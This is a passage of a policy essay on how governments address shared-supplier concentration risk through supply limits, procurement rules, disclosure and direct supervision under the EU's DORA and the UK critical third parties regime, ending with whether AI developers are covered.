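The problem is the same for AI. As Shelby observes, no firm can remove a shared dependency through its own controls. A bank's managers may also prefer to fail alongside everyone else, because customers are more forgiving of an outage that affects every bank than of one caused by a supplier that only their bank chose.

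### Limits, purchasing rules and disclosure

Governments can correct these incentives in several ways, most directly by limiting dependence on any one supplier. The European Union's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024 sets a target that by 2030 no single outside country should provide more than 65% of the EU's yearly consumption of any strategic raw material. The target applies to the EU as a whole and doesn't oblige any particular company to switch suppliers.

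A binding limit would be harder to design. Somebody has to choose the number, and in the hospital example the best share for the main supplier was 87% or 88%, so a cap of 50% would have forced dozens of hospitals to pay more for protection than it was worth. A limit on each brand's share would also do nothing about reliance on an ingredient plant that several brands share. And if the leading product is much better than the rest, a cap makes some buyers use a worse one.

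Public purchasing rules leave private buyers free to choose, and the government pays for the extra variety. A 2023 German law requires health insurers' tenders for antibiotics to include products whose active ingredient comes from Europe. It also requires manufacturers to keep six months' stock of medicines they supply under discount contracts with insurers.

A government could also change how it scores bids. South Africa's formula gives 90 of 100 points for price, and a bid 10% above the lowest loses nine of them. If the other ten points went to firms whose ingredient came from a plant no other winner used, such a firm could win while charging up to about 11% more than the lowest bidder. Officials would have to verify where the ingredient came from, and the firm's price would have to cover the cost of a smaller plant. The effect also depends on the government's share of the market, which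 is small for AI.

Disclosure costs less, and helps buyers who have unknowingly bought from two suppliers with a common dependency. But it doesn't change the incentive to share a supplier. The hospitals in the example know they share one and stay with it anyway. A published list of which companies depend on which suppliers would also help attackers choose a target. Giving the list only to regulators reduces that danger, but then buyers have to rely on the regulators to act on it.

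Direct supervision leaves hospitals dependent on the shared supplier but is meant to make it fail less often. This may reduce average harm more than diversifying would, but it does less to limit harm in the worst year. If supervisors could halve the main supplier's chance of failing, the hospitals' average harm would fall by £500,000 a year, compared with £31,200 from diversifying. But when the main supplier did fail, the harm would still be £100 million, compared with about £77 million if 12 hospitals used the second supplier.

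### How the EU supervises shared suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest with direct supervision. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems and report serious incidents. The first annual report on those incidents attributed about a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

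DORA also creates the pooled inventory that the hospitals with a hidden shared supplier lacked. Each financial firm keeps a register of its technology contracts and important subcontractors. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's three financial authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, collect these registers and assess how many firms depend on each supplier, whether it supports essential functions and how easily firms could replace it. A supplier they judge critical can object before the decision is final.

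In November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical to the financial sector. They include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also lists Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP.

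Each supplier has one of the three authorities as its lead supervisor. The lead supervisor can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the lead supervisor can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. It cannot fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to stop using the supplier, but all its customers would then need a replacement at once, so regulators have reason to avoid giving that order.

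Many of the 19 are subsidiaries of foreign companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, January 2026) reported doubts about how much control European regulators would really have over the American cloud providers.

### How the UK regime differs

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties", normally on the advice of the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. The three regulators then jointly supervise the suppliers it designates. HM Treasury (2024) said that it can also designate a supplier without their advice, and that it expects to designate only a small share of the financial sector's suppliers.

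The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock, itself a financial firm, is on the list because other financial institutions use its investment software.

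Designated suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The regulators can also make and enforce rules specifically for these suppliers, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). The regulators' powers cover only the services on which the financial system depends.

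Supervising cloud providers also costs money, and regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover it (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026). If the providers pay and pass the cost on, their customers will share the cost of protection that none of them had reason to buy alone.

Designation could also backfire if banks treat it as a seal of approval and move even more of their work to the designated suppliers. In *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the FCA stresses that designation is not the same as authorisation, and that financial firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures. Neither regime limits how many firms can use one supplier.

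### Are AI developers covered?

By early December 2026, neither the EU nor the UK had designated a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks use some of these developers' models through designated cloud companies, and Google develops its own models, so regulators can examine part of the supply chain. But a cloud company controls the computers and not how OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model, so inspecting its data centres would not reveal that an update had made the model worse.

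Pressure to include AI developers is growing. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury has since designated cloud providers, but not AI specialists. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of the systems that matter most to financial firms, which it calls "high-materiality" systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

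At a conference in Paris on 2 December, EU officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the officials gave no timetable and that some AI companies have expressed interest in joining, perhaps because supervision would reassure banks. DORA and the UK regime also cover only finance. A hospital or an airline that uses the same model would benefit from any general improvement in the model's reliability, but neither regime gives hospital or airline regulators power over the developer.

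Rules already require banks to prepare for losing an AI supplier. British firms must set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption they could accept, for each important service and show that they could stay within it in a severe but plausible crisis. Shelby argues that firms usually define this as a length of time, which does not cover a model that becomes less accurate without anyone noticing. He suggests that firms also decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as having failed. A lender, for example, could switch to its loan officers once the model's predictions of who will repay differ too much from who actually does.
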